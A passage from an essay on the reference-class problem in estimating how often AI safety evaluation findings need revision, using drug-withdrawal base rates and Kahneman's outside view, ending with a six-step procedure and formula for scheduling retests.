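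All of these estimates depend on the decision to start from the drug record. An event can belong to many classes, and its probability can change with the class, a problem the philosopher Alan Hájek examines in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. The release of GPT-5.4, for example, was a release by OpenAI, a release of AI software and the launch of a product after limited testing. Past cases in each class would give a different rate.

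Many philosophers see this as a fatal problem for frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies in groups of cases. Hájek argues that rival views have versions of the problem too, including subjectivism, the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. So an evaluator who calls 14.4% a personal starting estimate still needs a reason to start there instead of at 2% or 50%.

Psychologists have a good argument for using past cases despite this difficulty. Daniel Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* describes a team writing a school textbook on decision making. After a year of good progress, its members expected to finish in about two more years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had not used it in his own estimate. The team finished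 eight years later.

Kahneman calls a forecast from the details of one's own project the inside view, and a forecast from similar past projects the outside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics on past cases. An AI developer that relies only on its own test results is taking the inside view. The results may be accurate, but they leave out problems nobody thought to test for, just as the textbook team did not foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that delayed it.

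Kahneman regards the accuracy of the expert's figures as a fluke, and says that the method works only if the reference class is "properly chosen". His own example was easy because the expert knew several teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. *The outside view* describes another favourable case, in which planners used a database of major projects built by the researcher Bent Flyvbjerg to correct cost estimates for schemes such as London's Crossrail. A new railway resembles earlier railways, and researchers can measure the cost of each in the same way. AI has no comparable database of safety conclusions.

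The main objection is that the choice of reference class can determine the answer in advance. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that people first have to decide which events are similar, which is itself a judgement about the case. If so, outside views might rest entirely on inside views.

The estimate for AI depends heavily on which drug rate is used. For ten independent models on sale for a year, the withdrawal rate gives a 1.6% chance of at least one event, while the rate for cancer drugs given accelerated approval gives 86%. A developer could choose the lower figure and a critic the higher one without either making an arithmetical mistake.

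Most of that spread, however, comes from how the event is defined, not from which drugs are counted. When the event is a postmarket safety action, the three available rates run only from 3.1% to 4.6% a year. An evaluator who specifies exactly what counts as a failure therefore has much less freedom to choose a convenient rate. The objection remains strong against applying drug rates to AI, because drug data cannot show whether doing so is sound.

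### A procedure for an evaluator

An evaluator can limit these problems by making the choices before looking at the rates, and by writing them down:

1. **Define the event.** It should be something an outsider can check. One example is "the developer raises the model's stated risk, or restricts its use, because of evidence that emerged after release".
2. **Define the unit.** This could be one set of weights with its safeguards. Models that share a base model or training methods should be listed as a family, so that nobody mistakes them for independent cases.
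3. **Choose the clock.** Calendar time suits a model that stays the same. If the developer releases a new version every two months, the evaluator should also do the calculation by version and report both results.
4. **Take a range of rates.** For the event in step 1, the closest drug events have hazard rates between 0.9% and 4.6% a year. The evaluator should list every class considered, including those that make the model look bad.
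5. **Adjust the range.** Each adjustment needs a reason and a size, and any weight given to AI's own record should be stated. Where the direction is unknown, the evaluator should widen the range instead of moving it. AI models get less screening than drugs, but no regulator orders corrections, so the observed rate could be higher or lower. Allowing a factor of two either way gives roughly 0.45% to 9% a year.
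6. **Set a date for retesting.** The evaluator decides how large a chance of failure is acceptable before someone checks again. If that chance is a and the hazard rate is h, the time until the retest is −ln(1 − a)/h.

Suppose an evaluation finds that a model falls short of a weapons threshold, and the evaluator will accept a 1% chance that the finding will need revision before the next test. At a revision rate of 3.1% a year, the retest is due after about four months. At 9% it is due after six weeks, and at 0.45% after more than two years, by which time most models are no longer on sale. When a mistake could be disastrous, the evaluator should use the highest rate in the range.

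For a finding about flattery, a 5% chance might be acceptable. At 3.1% a year, that would allow 20 months before a retest, which is longer than most models last. The evaluator should still retest sooner if the developer changes the weights or gives the model a powerful new tool.
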